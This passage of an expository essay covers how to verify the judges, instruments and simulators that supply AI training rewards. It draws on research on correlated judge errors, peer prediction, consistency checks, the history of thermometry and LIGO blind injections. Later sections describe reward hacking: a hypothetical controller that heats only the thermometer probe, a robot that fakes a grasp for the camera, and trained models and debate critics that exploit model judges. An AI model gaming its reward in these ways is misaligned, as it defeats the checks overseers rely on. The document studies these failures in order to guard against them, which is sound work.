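| Hossain and colleagues, 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with a low equivalent number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried every three-member jury they could form from their five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, a negligible gain over the best single model's 89.55%. Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on two of three sets of sentences. Replacing the majority vote with Dawid and Skene's procedure raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one set but lowered it from 72.0%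 to 70.7% on another. Accuracy can fall in this way when the procedure treats shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that ordinary language models used as judges share errors with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The language models repeated 96% of the wrong answers Jev was most confident about, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these answers may not be real mistakes, since the human raters disagreed about most of the cases that several people had rated.

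Hossain and colleagues found that errors were least correlated between strong and weak models, at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because the small models made many errors of their own. The laboratory might get more from weaker models by using them to flag questions for closer review than by giving them a vote.

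There is less evidence about people. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But Kohli drew ten of the hundred labels for each pair at random, so the estimate can't show whether particular people share habits or training. It also counts a mistake that most of the hundred people made as the right answer, so it misses misconceptions common to most judges, which are what the laboratory has to worry about.

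The laboratory can measure the correlation among its own judges on a set of questions with known answers. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 questions. Hossain and colleagues also recommend keeping a small trusted set of this kind, and treating each question, rather than each vote, as one observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two sets of answers, counting votes separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted questions. The measured correlation may still underestimate the correlation on questions without known answers, because a misconception that most experts share is more likely to survive where nobody can look up the answer.

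### Asking judges to predict one another

Verdicts alone can't distinguish an informed minority from a mistaken one. Peer prediction tries to do so by using what judges' answers or expectations reveal about other judges' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) illustrates the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The answer is 4. The obvious answer, 3, is the ratio of the radii, but travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. The person who set this puzzle for an American university entrance exam in 1982 got the answer wrong.

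Someone who knows that the answer to a geometry problem is 4 can usually predict that most people will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4. An observer who can't solve the problem can therefore ask each of them to guess the other's answer, and use the guesses to work out which of the two is better informed.

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned this observation into a voting rule in 2017. Each judge gives an answer and also estimates what share of judges will give each answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given by a larger share of judges than the judges predicted on average.

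Suppose the laboratory asks judges whether doubling a control group of pupils who did not volunteer would correct for the volunteers being keener. The right answer is no, but 65% of judges say yes.

| | Share of judges | Share they expect to say yes | Share they expect to say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who say yes | 65% | 90% | 10% |
| Judges who say no | 35% | 75% | 25% |
| Average prediction | | 85% | 15% |

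Thirty-five percent of judges said no, but on average the judges had predicted that only 15% would. The surprisingly popular rule therefore selects no, whereas a majority vote would select yes.

To see why the rule can work, suppose all the judges know that 35% of them would say no if no were right, and 5% would say no if yes were right. None of them is sure which answer is right, so each predicts that between 5% and 35% will say no. The share who actually say no is higher than predicted if no is right (35%) and lower if yes is right (5%), so the right answer is surprisingly popular either way. The predictions in the table are almost exactly what judges would give if they all started with a 22% chance that no is right and then updated it correctly based on their own opinion.

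The rule therefore replaces the answer key with assumptions about the judges' beliefs. The judges must have the same understanding of how opinions would divide in each case, reason correctly from it, and report honestly, and each answer must be more common when it is right than when it is wrong. The rule can fail badly when these assumptions don't hold. Suppose a fifth of the judges learned a misconception on the same course. They know that few others share it and predict that 15% will answer as they do. The rest have never heard of the course and predict 3%. The average prediction is about 5%, so the false answer is surprisingly popular at 20%, even though the judges who gave it would have done so whether it was right or not. The rule also fails if every judge holds the misconception, because there is no informed minority to identify.

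Honesty is a problem of its own, because judges who expect to be paid for agreeing with the majority may report what they think the majority believes. In 2004 Prelec proposed a scoring scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, to remove this incentive. In its simplest form, a judge who gives answer k earns

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}.$$

$x_j$ is the share of judges who gave answer j, $y_j$ is the share that this judge predicted, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of all the judges' predictions for answer k. The first term rewards her for giving a surprisingly popular answer. In the table's example, it is about +0.93 for no and −0.26 for yes. The second term is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

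Prelec proved that, in a large group with shared beliefs of the kind described above, each judge does best in expectation by answering honestly if the others do. The others' honesty matters because if all the judges swapped yes and no, each would earn the same score as if they had all answered honestly. As with the two square roots in the three-judge case, the laboratory can't tell from the scores alone whether the answers are honest or swapped.

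Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to train and evaluate AI models. They reward one model's answer according to how much it helps a third model predict a second model's answer, so nobody has to know which answer is right. In their experiments, training on this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* also reports that the method resisted deception better as the gap in ability between the predicting model and the models under evaluation widened. This would suit the laboratory, whose judges are weaker than the system they supervise.

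Repairing deliberate damage is still far from removing errors that every model makes. If two models have the same misconception, one's wrong answer helps predict the other's, so the wrong answer can earn the reward. The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest this would happen often. The reward also fails when only one model knows something, because its answer then does not help predict anyone else's. Qiu and colleagues suggest large and varied groups of models and people as a remedy for this and for collusion, but they regard that as a heuristic and list resistance to collusion among the problems for future work.

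### Contradictions that prove an error

The laboratory can also look for answers that can't all be right. It could ask judges whether a control group rules out volunteers' keenness as an explanation, and ask the same judges on another day whether keenness could still explain the result. Answering yes to both questions, or no to both, is a contradiction. If the laboratory asks 1,000 such pairs of questions and finds 60 contradictions, at least 60 of the 2,000 answers (3%) are wrong. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess over the laboratory's 2% bound, so the laboratory would have to abandon that bound for questions of this kind, even without knowing which answers were wrong.

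Consistency checks can prove a minimum error rate but never a maximum, because a judge who answers two related questions wrongly can be as consistent as one who answers both correctly.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. They found that a chess program far stronger than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules of chess. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible. In a test of bail decisions, a model recommended releasing a defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record. In each case, we can tell that the system made a mistake without knowing the correct answer.

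In 2024, Paleka and colleagues applied the idea to language models' forecasts and found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore help compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. The laboratory would need known answers to establish the same relationship among its judges, and even then the correlation would not show how accurate the most consistent judge is.

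Contradictions between judges also prove that at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this to detect inaccurate judges. The user sets the accuracy each judge must reach, and a program goes through the possible combinations of how many questions have each correct answer. If no combination would allow all the judges to meet the requirement, at least one has failed it. For the laboratory's yes-or-no questions, the simplest version needs no program. If two panels disagree on 6% of questions, at least one is wrong on more than 2%, because two panels that were each wrong on at most 2% could disagree on at most 4%.

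The alarm doesn't show which panel has failed. Suppose a third panel disagrees with the first on 6% of questions and with the second on only 1%. Although this suggests that the first panel has failed, the other two may agree only because they share a mistake. If the first panel is within the bound, both of the others must be outside it.

Corrada-Emmanuel assumes that the test is valid and that right answers exist, and stresses that the alarm does not go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. The logic is sound, but the published example needs correcting. In it, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each graded 25 comparisons as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on each of the three grades. However, a key with 5 wins for A, 15 for B and 5 ties would allow this. Given the grades they gave,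 GPT-4 could have got 5, 10 and 5 of these right, respectively, and the researchers 3, 15 and 3. The calculation behind such an alarm is therefore worth checking, since the alarm is useful only because it never goes off without cause.

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tries to establish something positive about a judge, again without right answers. The method requires a rubric, a written list of criteria that determine the right label. After labelling an item, the evaluator must produce a similar item that should receive the same label for the same reasons. A verifier then chooses at random between two challenges, one about whether the two items match in their detailed structure and one about whether they give the same results on the rubric. An evaluator that does not know how to label the item may be able to prepare for one challenge but not both.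 De Wynter puts its chance of surviving a round at 1/4, so its chance of surviving three rounds is 1 in 64.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. With the correct rubric, it passed the challenges for about 87% of items, and its labels were right 76% of the time. With a different rubric, it passed for about 1% of items, and its labels were right 52% of the time. The challenges therefore clearly separated when it could do the task from when it was almost guessing.

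De Wynter connects passing with accuracy by assuming that the right label follows from the rubric and that the evaluator bluffs on exactly the items it labels wrongly. The first assumption would fail if the laboratory's rubric contained the misconception about large control groups, because a judge who applied the rubric perfectly would pass every challenge and still approve unsound plans. De Wynter accepts that the trust is only relative to the rubric. The second assumption failed in one of the paper's experiments, in which the evaluator was a simple program called a decision tree that labelled strings of zeros and ones. It passed the challenges on every item, but only 62% of its labels were right.

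## Check assumptions about instruments, simulators and other physical processes

Some training signals come from instruments instead of judges. Suppose the laboratory also wants an AI system to run a bioreactor, a heated and stirred vessel in which cells make a useful protein. The system practises in a simulator and then moves to a real five-litre vessel, where it earns reward when a thermometer reads 37°C and when an assay shows plenty of protein in a sample. The assay is a test that estimates the amount of protein from how much ultraviolet light the sample absorbs.

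The laboratory now assumes that the thermometer's reading is the temperature of the whole broth, that the simulated vessel responds to heating and stirring as the real one does, and that the amount of ultraviolet light absorbed indicates the amount of protein. The last assumption could fail because dying cells release DNA, which also absorbs ultraviolet light, so the system could earn reward for killing cells.

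A laboratory can usually check an instrument against a more accurate one, much as it checks judges on questions with known answers. But it can't check the most accurate instrument available this way. The people who first calibrated thermometers, for example, had no better instrument to compare them with.

### Thermometers before there was a temperature scale

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how thermometer makers marked a tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. A steady boiling point was hard to get. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts how Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Experimenters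 eventually got a more reliable reference by putting the thermometer in steam at a fixed pressure.

Thermometers that agreed at both calibration marks still disagreed between them. According to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one reads 44°C and a water one 26°C. Equally spaced degrees on the tube represent equal steps of temperature only if the fluid expands evenly. To test this, an experimenter would have to heat the fluid in equal steps of temperature, which she could measure only with a thermometer she already trusted.

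De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale ice melted at 0 degrees and water boiled at 80, so he expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to reach 40 when mixed, and he calculated other mixtures in the same way. In the equal mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler, and settling the dispute would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

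In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another in the same conditions, which he called comparability. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, it must at least pass this test. He varied details that should make no difference, such as the glass in mercury thermometers.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
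|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 100.00°C | 100.00°C |
| 200°C | 201.25°C | 199.70°C |
| 300°C | 305.72°C | 301.08°C |
| 350°C | 360.50°C | 354.00°C |

By 350°C, the readings of the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. When Regnault varied the density of the air inside air thermometers, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C.

This test requires almost no theory of heat. It assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and neither logic nor experience can prove it. Regnault did use a mercury thermometer in his apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error in this measurement would hardly have affected the result.

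### What agreement between thermometers left open

Regnault's results are stronger evidence against mercury thermometers than for air thermometers. Two mercury thermometers read 354.0°C and 360.5°C in the same conditions, so at least one must be wrong, but air thermometers that agree could still all be wrong. Suppose we replaced every air thermometer reading t with t²/100. Readings of 0 and 100 would stay the same and 50 would become 25, but thermometers that had agreed exactly would still do so. Agreement therefore can't show which scale is evenly spaced. Similarly, agreement among human judges can't reveal an error they all share.

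Regnault also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. As the NYU notes point out, comparability is inconclusive if several types of thermometer pass but disagree with one another, or if none passes.

Some philosophers concluded that people have to settle untestable assumptions by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives Hans Reichenbach's example, the assumption that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. No experiment could rule out an undetectable force that stretches everything equally, so Reichenbach treated the assumption as a rule for using the word "length". According to the entry, this view makes standards look arbitrary and fixed, although scientists choose them on evidence and later replace them with more accurate ones.

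Chang's alternative is what he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn something, then correct the standard with what they learned. His example is Daniel Fahrenheit's attempt to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel's starting temperature affected the result, so the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what Fahrenheit was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that temperature and repeating. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60°C and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. Starting the vessel at 50°C gives a reading of 59°C. Starting at 59°C gives 59.9°C, and starting at 59.9°C gives 59.99°C.

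The error shrinks because only a tenth of it carries over from each round to the next. Refinement doesn't always work this well. The NYU notes compare it with Newton's method for solving equations, which can fail to converge if the first guess is poor.

In thermometry, successive rounds did settle. Claude Pouillet connected an air thermometer, an electrical one and several alcohol ones, and their readings of the freezing point of mercury converged on about −40°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and his experiments with James Joule helped connect that definition to readings from real gas thermometers. Experimenters could then justify correcting an air thermometer without relying on its agreement with other air thermometers. The choice of scale was still partly a matter of convention. Kelvin proposed one absolute scale and later revised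 it, and both versions rank bodies from cold to hot in the same order, so scientists chose between them partly for the simplicity of the resulting laws.

The laboratory can repeat Regnault's test on its bioreactor by putting several probes in different casings at different depths. If they disagree, at least one of them is not showing the temperature of the whole broth. If they agree, the laboratory should add a probe that works on a different principle. The encyclopedia describes the same strategy for an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. Because the thermometer itself relies on expansion, she can avoid circularity by first calibrating it against a gas thermometer that measures pressure at constant volume.

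### Known signals and the experimenters' regress

An experimenter looking for something nobody has detected has no second instrument to calibrate against. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, using large metal bars that should ring when a wave passes. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. Physicists needed working bars to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they couldn't tell which bars worked without already knowing the answer.

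The sociologist Harry Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Perovic (2017) summarises Collins's view in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. On this view, scientists consider an instrument good because it gives good results, and the results good because the instrument is good, until an agreement that comes largely from outside the experiment breaks the circle. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 no one believed Weber had seen the waves, though Weber never changed his mind.

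Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration removes the circularity. Experimenters can feed an instrument an artificial signal of known size and check whether it responds correctly, whatever they believe about the phenomenon. Physicists did this with the bars, using electrostatic pulses. Collins answers on his Cardiff University page that one can still dispute whether an electrostatic push affects a bar as a gravitational wave would, and that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the test.

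Franklin accepts that artificial signals guarantee nothing, but he thinks the physicists had good reasons to trust them. His reply seems right, if incomplete. Calibration replaces the question of whether the detector works with the narrower question of whether a bar responds the same way to two kinds of push. Physicists can investigate that question without first deciding whether Weber detected anything.

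With later detectors, they could also test the analysts. LIGO, an American observatory, and Virgo, its European partner, compare the lengths of two long arms at right angles, and staff can imitate a gravitational wave by moving the mirrors. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed that during the 2009–2010 run a few colleagues would secretly add false signals (blind injections), or none, and keep the answer in an envelope until the searches were complete. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists six times for blind injections and tests of the procedure, the last on 16 September 2010.

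That last signal, known as the Big Dog, looked like a neutron star, the dense remnant of a larger star, spiralling into a black hole. The analysts estimated that noise would produce a signal like it about once in 7,000 years. According to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*, they alerted robotic telescopes and a space telescope, which took images over the following days. Fairhurst reports in *The Big Dog "GW event"* that the collaboration approved a paper announcing the discovery shortly before its management revealed in March 2011 that the signal was false.

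The Big Dog injection tested the whole chain, from the mirrors to the people who approved the paper. A single success can't establish a success rate, since a team that recognised only one such signal in twenty would still have a 5% chance of passing. The collaboration gets better estimates of its software's success rate from the many simulated signals it adds openly. The Big Dog was also an imperfect imitation, because its makers had used outdated software that reversed the sign of one data stream. The analysts found the signal anyway, so their search could tolerate that flaw. But Collins, writing before LIGO's first accepted detection in 2015, could fairly ask what other differences between false and real waves nobody had noticed.

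The laboratory can test its assay with a known signal by adding a measured amount of protein to a sample. Suppose a sample contains 3 grams of protein per litre, and its DNA absorbs as much light as another gram of protein per litre would, so the assay reads 4. After the laboratory adds 2 grams of protein per litre, the assay reads 6, which is the right increase. This test would reveal an assay that responds too weakly to protein, but not one that always reads 1 gram per litre too high. To find that error, the laboratory also needs a sample with DNA and no protein, so someone has to suspect this kind of interference before designing the test.

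### Why a simulator that fits the data may still be wrong

A simulator contains assumptions about many processes at once. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a simulator of a natural system, meaning demonstrate that it is true. Natural systems are open, meaning that conditions outside the model may matter, whereas a mathematical statement can be proved because its premises settle everything relevant to it. For example, a groundwater model needs values for how easily water flows through rock everywhere in a region, but its users have measurements from only a few places, and those measurements also depend on assumptions.

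If the model's output doesn't match observations, something is wrong, although its makers may not know what. Even if it matches, a different model might match equally well. Similarly, the picks of the laboratory's judges could fit a formula perfectly and still contain a bias. Two mistakes can also cancel. Suppose the bioreactor simulator overstates both the heater's power and the vessel's rate of heat loss by 10%. The simulated broth will warm up about 10% too quickly but settle at the right temperature, so a test of the final temperature will not reveal either mistake.

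The difference between two models may become important only outside the range of the data. Suppose the simulator sets the drag on the bioreactor's stirrer equal to its speed v, in suitable units, while the real drag is $0.95v+0.05v^2$. The laboratory has tested speeds up to 1. The gap between the two laws is

$$v-(0.95v+0.05v^2)=0.05\,v(1-v),$$

which is largest at a speed of 0.5, where it equals 0.0125. At a speed of 1, the top of the tested range, the laws agree exactly.

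| Speed | Drag in the simulator | Real drag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.5 |

If each measurement of drag has a standard error of 0.05, the laboratory would need 64 measurements at a speed of 0.5, but only one at a speed of 2, for the gap to reach two standard errors. At a speed of 10, the stirrer takes 145 units of power, not the 100 that the simulator predicts, so a motor that can deliver 120 would be too weak for the vessel even though it works in the simulator.

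Modellers often tune a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails the test and the modellers then adjust it again, which turns the test data into more tuning data. The laboratory would make the same mistake if it revised its simulator after each failed trial and reported only the trial that passed.

Success on past data has also been a poor guide to the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had made accurate predictions. Some modellers had tuned their models on records too short to include the range of conditions that later occurred. Others had misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in outside conditions, such as the climate.

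Oreskes and colleagues argue that observations can still confirm a model, but only to a degree, and that numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. The laboratory would learn more from one test of the stirrer at a speed of 2 than from dozens of further tests below 1.

### Testing a simulator for a stated use

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, accepts that a match with data cannot establish a model's scientific content, but he keeps the word "validation" for the more limited claim that a model meets set performance requirements for a given purpose and context. The model's makers have to state all three before they test it, and test it again if the context changes. By this standard, the false drag law is valid for predicting drag to within 0.02 at speeds up to 1, even though it fails at 10. Other modellers dislike the word, and *Ground-water models* (1993) argues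 that calling a model valid misleads members of the public who take it to mean that the model is correct.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further than Rykiel and argues that trying to confirm a model as a whole is misguided, because modellers usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. It can also do harm, because people who hear that observations have confirmed a model may trust its untested outputs. Parker proposes asking instead whether a model is adequate for a purpose, and distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability across a type of use. Adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the model. In her example, forecasters use a model to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea above dangerous levels at particular places within 48 hours. The model is adequate if the forecasters, working in their usual way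 and conditions, are very likely to be right.

This lets the laboratory replace the vague claim that its simulator is realistic with the testable claim that controllers trained in the simulator will keep the real five-litre vessel within half a degree of 37°C for a week in at least 95% of runs. By the calculation used for judges, 59 independent runs without a failure would support this claim at 95% confidence. It would not cover a 5,000-litre vessel.

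Parker's approach helps most where the outcome soon becomes known. Hurricane forecasters learn within two days whether they were right. Oreskes and colleagues were concerned with models of nuclear waste sites, where modellers must predict conditions over far longer periods than anyone can observe. Stating a model's purpose clearly doesn't give them those observations, so they have to rely on what they can confirm about the processes involved.

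Training adds a difficulty that forecasters don't have, because it searches for behaviour that scores well in the simulator. Suppose the reward rises with stirring speed, because stirring supplies the cells with oxygen, and falls with power use. The false drag law underestimates the power that fast stirring needs, so training will push the system towards the speeds at which the simulator is most wrong.

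This can happen even when the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers would perform equally well in the real vessel, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The controller with the highest simulated score will on average be 3.2 points worse in reality than in the simulator. A test on randomly chosen controllers would miss this, because their errors would average zero. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI-generated research, where optimisation skews mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

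The laboratory should therefore run its real-world tests on the controllers that training selects. It can also vary the uncertain parts of the simulator during training, for example by using a different drag law in each practice run, so that no controller can succeed by exploiting a single law. This helps only if some of the simulated laws are close to the real one. If the selected controllers stir at speeds where nobody has measured drag, the laboratory can measure it there, correct the simulator and train again. This is a form of successive refinement and, as in thermometry, it is not guaranteed to settle, because each correction may lead training to a different untested condition.

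### When the trained system can change the reading

A thermometer's makers can study in advance how it might go wrong when used only for observation, but when its reading determines a reward, the behaviour of the trained system can also make it go wrong. Suppose warm liquid feed enters a bioreactor next to the probe. The system may learn to release a little feed whenever the probe starts to cool, so that the probe reads 37°C while the rest of the broth is at 34°C. The probe would pass any calibration test because it correctly measures the temperature at its tip. The false assumption is that the tip and the broth have the same temperature, which was true until the system learned to earn reward by warming only the area around the tip.

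OpenAI described a similar case in 2017. People judged videos of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object, and researchers used their judgements to train the robot. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Physical laws let the laboratory catch some of these failures without knowing the true temperature. Five litres of broth, which is mostly water, take about 21 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If a 100-watt heater is the only source of heat, this takes at least three and a half minutes. If the reading rises by a degree in 20 seconds, something must have warmed the probe more than the broth. This proves an error without an answer key, as a contradiction between two verdicts does. This check would not detect a system that warms the probe slowly.

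The laboratory can also compare the rewarded instrument with measurements that aren't used in the reward. For example, it might purify and weigh the protein from batches chosen at random after they are finished. If the assay is misleading in 10% of batches, 29 such checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one misleading batch. But if the laboratory keeps retraining the system until the checks pass, it is selecting for systems that pass them. The checks then have the same weakness as test data that has been used for tuning, and the laboratory will need a new kind of check.

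Instruments are easier to check than judges in other respects. An engineer can take a thermometer apart, replace one component and repeat a measurement in almost identical conditions, whereas a judge who sees the same question again may remember it. Arguments also can't change a thermometer's reading. These advantages matter less once a trained system can affect what reaches the instrument. The system that releases warm feed changes the evidence itself, whereas a persuasive debater changes how a judge interprets it. The robot's judges may have interpreted the videos sensibly and still been wrong.

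The methods of thermometry can also be applied to human judgement. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that tests based on people's sense of smell count as measurements, face the same problems of standardisation as physical ones, and improve through the same successive refinement. The laboratory could test its judges' verdicts in a similar way, by changing details that should make no difference, such as the order of the arguments, and checking whether the verdicts change. Regnault's assumption that there is only one right value would hold for questions about control groups but may fail for questions about acceptable risk.

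Experimenters could do more than check whether thermometers agreed, because physical laws connect temperature to other things they could measure, such as pressure and the work an engine does. Some of the judges' questions can be checked in a similar way. For example, the laboratory can simulate a trial in which keen pupils volunteer for tutoring that has no effect, and show that enlarging the control group of pupils who did not volunteer does not remove the bias. But for the question of whether a model that passes the safety test will behave well, the laboratory has no equally dependable law connecting the judges' verdict to anything it can safely observe.

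## Test judges against a system that is trained to win their approval

An error rate measured on ordinary answers describes how often judges go wrong when no system is being trained to win their approval. Training rewards whatever the judges approve, including bad answers they approve by mistake, so it finds their errors as well as good answers. Longer and more intensive training finds more of these errors. Researchers call this optimisation pressure.

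### How a search makes rare errors common

Suppose that 1% of the reviews the laboratory's system might write of a plan are wrong, yet the judges rate them above every correct review. If the system writes one review, there is a 1% chance that it is one of these. If the system writes 100 and the laboratory keeps the one its judges rate highest, a single review of this kind among the 100 is enough to win. When a share q of possible reviews has this property and the system writes n of them independently, the chance that a wrong review wins is

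$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

| Share of reviews that are wrong but rated best | Best of 100 | Best of 500 | Best of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

Making judges ten times as reliable only delays the problem until the search is ten times as long. The transfer bound for hidden-answer tests gives no protection against this, because keeping the best of 100 reviews can make a particular review up to 100 times as common as it was before selection.

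Reinforcement learning also makes approved answers more likely in the next batch, so the system can repeat and vary a mistake that the judges approved. The system learns little from judges' random errors, but a systematic error in their judgement rewards the same kind of mistake every time.

### Model judges before and after training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on small language models that solved school mathematics problems. A second model judged each solution without seeing the right answer, and its approval was the reward. Wang, who had the right answers, counted how many wrong solutions each judge accepted as training went on. Before training, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions.

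The table shows four judges of a model with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems before training.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Test problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
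| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |

One wrong solution that a strong judge accepted was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

The Llama judge and the larger OLMo judge would have scored about the same on a test before training, but the OLMo judge deteriorated much further. Wang also tried to predict the deterioration from measurements taken before training, but a blind test on three new judges was inconclusive.

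To test how much the judges had limited progress, Wang repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then improved by about 5 percentage points, after showing no detectable improvement under any judge. The smaller model still showed no clear improvement, so its flat result under the Qwen judge may only mean that 150 steps were too few. But its performance did not collapse either, which suggests that the OLMo judges' verdicts caused the steep falls seen under those judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports the same kind of failure in models trained on their own verdicts.

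### Whether a critic protects the judge

A debate opponent should catch some of the errors that these judges missed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the judge is a model. Reward hacking means earning reward through flaws in the reward signal. In the debate version, one copy of a Gemini model solved a competition mathematics problem and another copy criticised the solution. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

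The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} .$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right. At first the judge accepts 630 of the right answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. Later it accepts 690 right answers and 240 wrong ones. Its approval rate rises from 69% to 93% although the answers are no better, and its MCC falls to 0.33. The share of correct verdicts falls less, from 87% to 75%, because a judge who accepted everything would be correct 70% of the time.

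When the solver trained without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic (debate), it stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Debate raised the peak only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak. This matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

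The protection depended on the judge's ability to reason at length and on a limit on the length of critiques. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, its MCC fell faster, and accuracy came close to the level reached with the standard judge only when the solver could reply to the critic. Without a limit on critique length, the critic learned to exploit the judge and won almost every debate. The researchers therefore capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they expect debate training to result in judge hacking by default without some such restriction. However, the cap may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which the paper discusses, debate training raised accuracy even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

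One of the paper's negative results is relevant to the laboratory's RLHF stage, where judges compare two reviews. The system being trained learned to exploit the model judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

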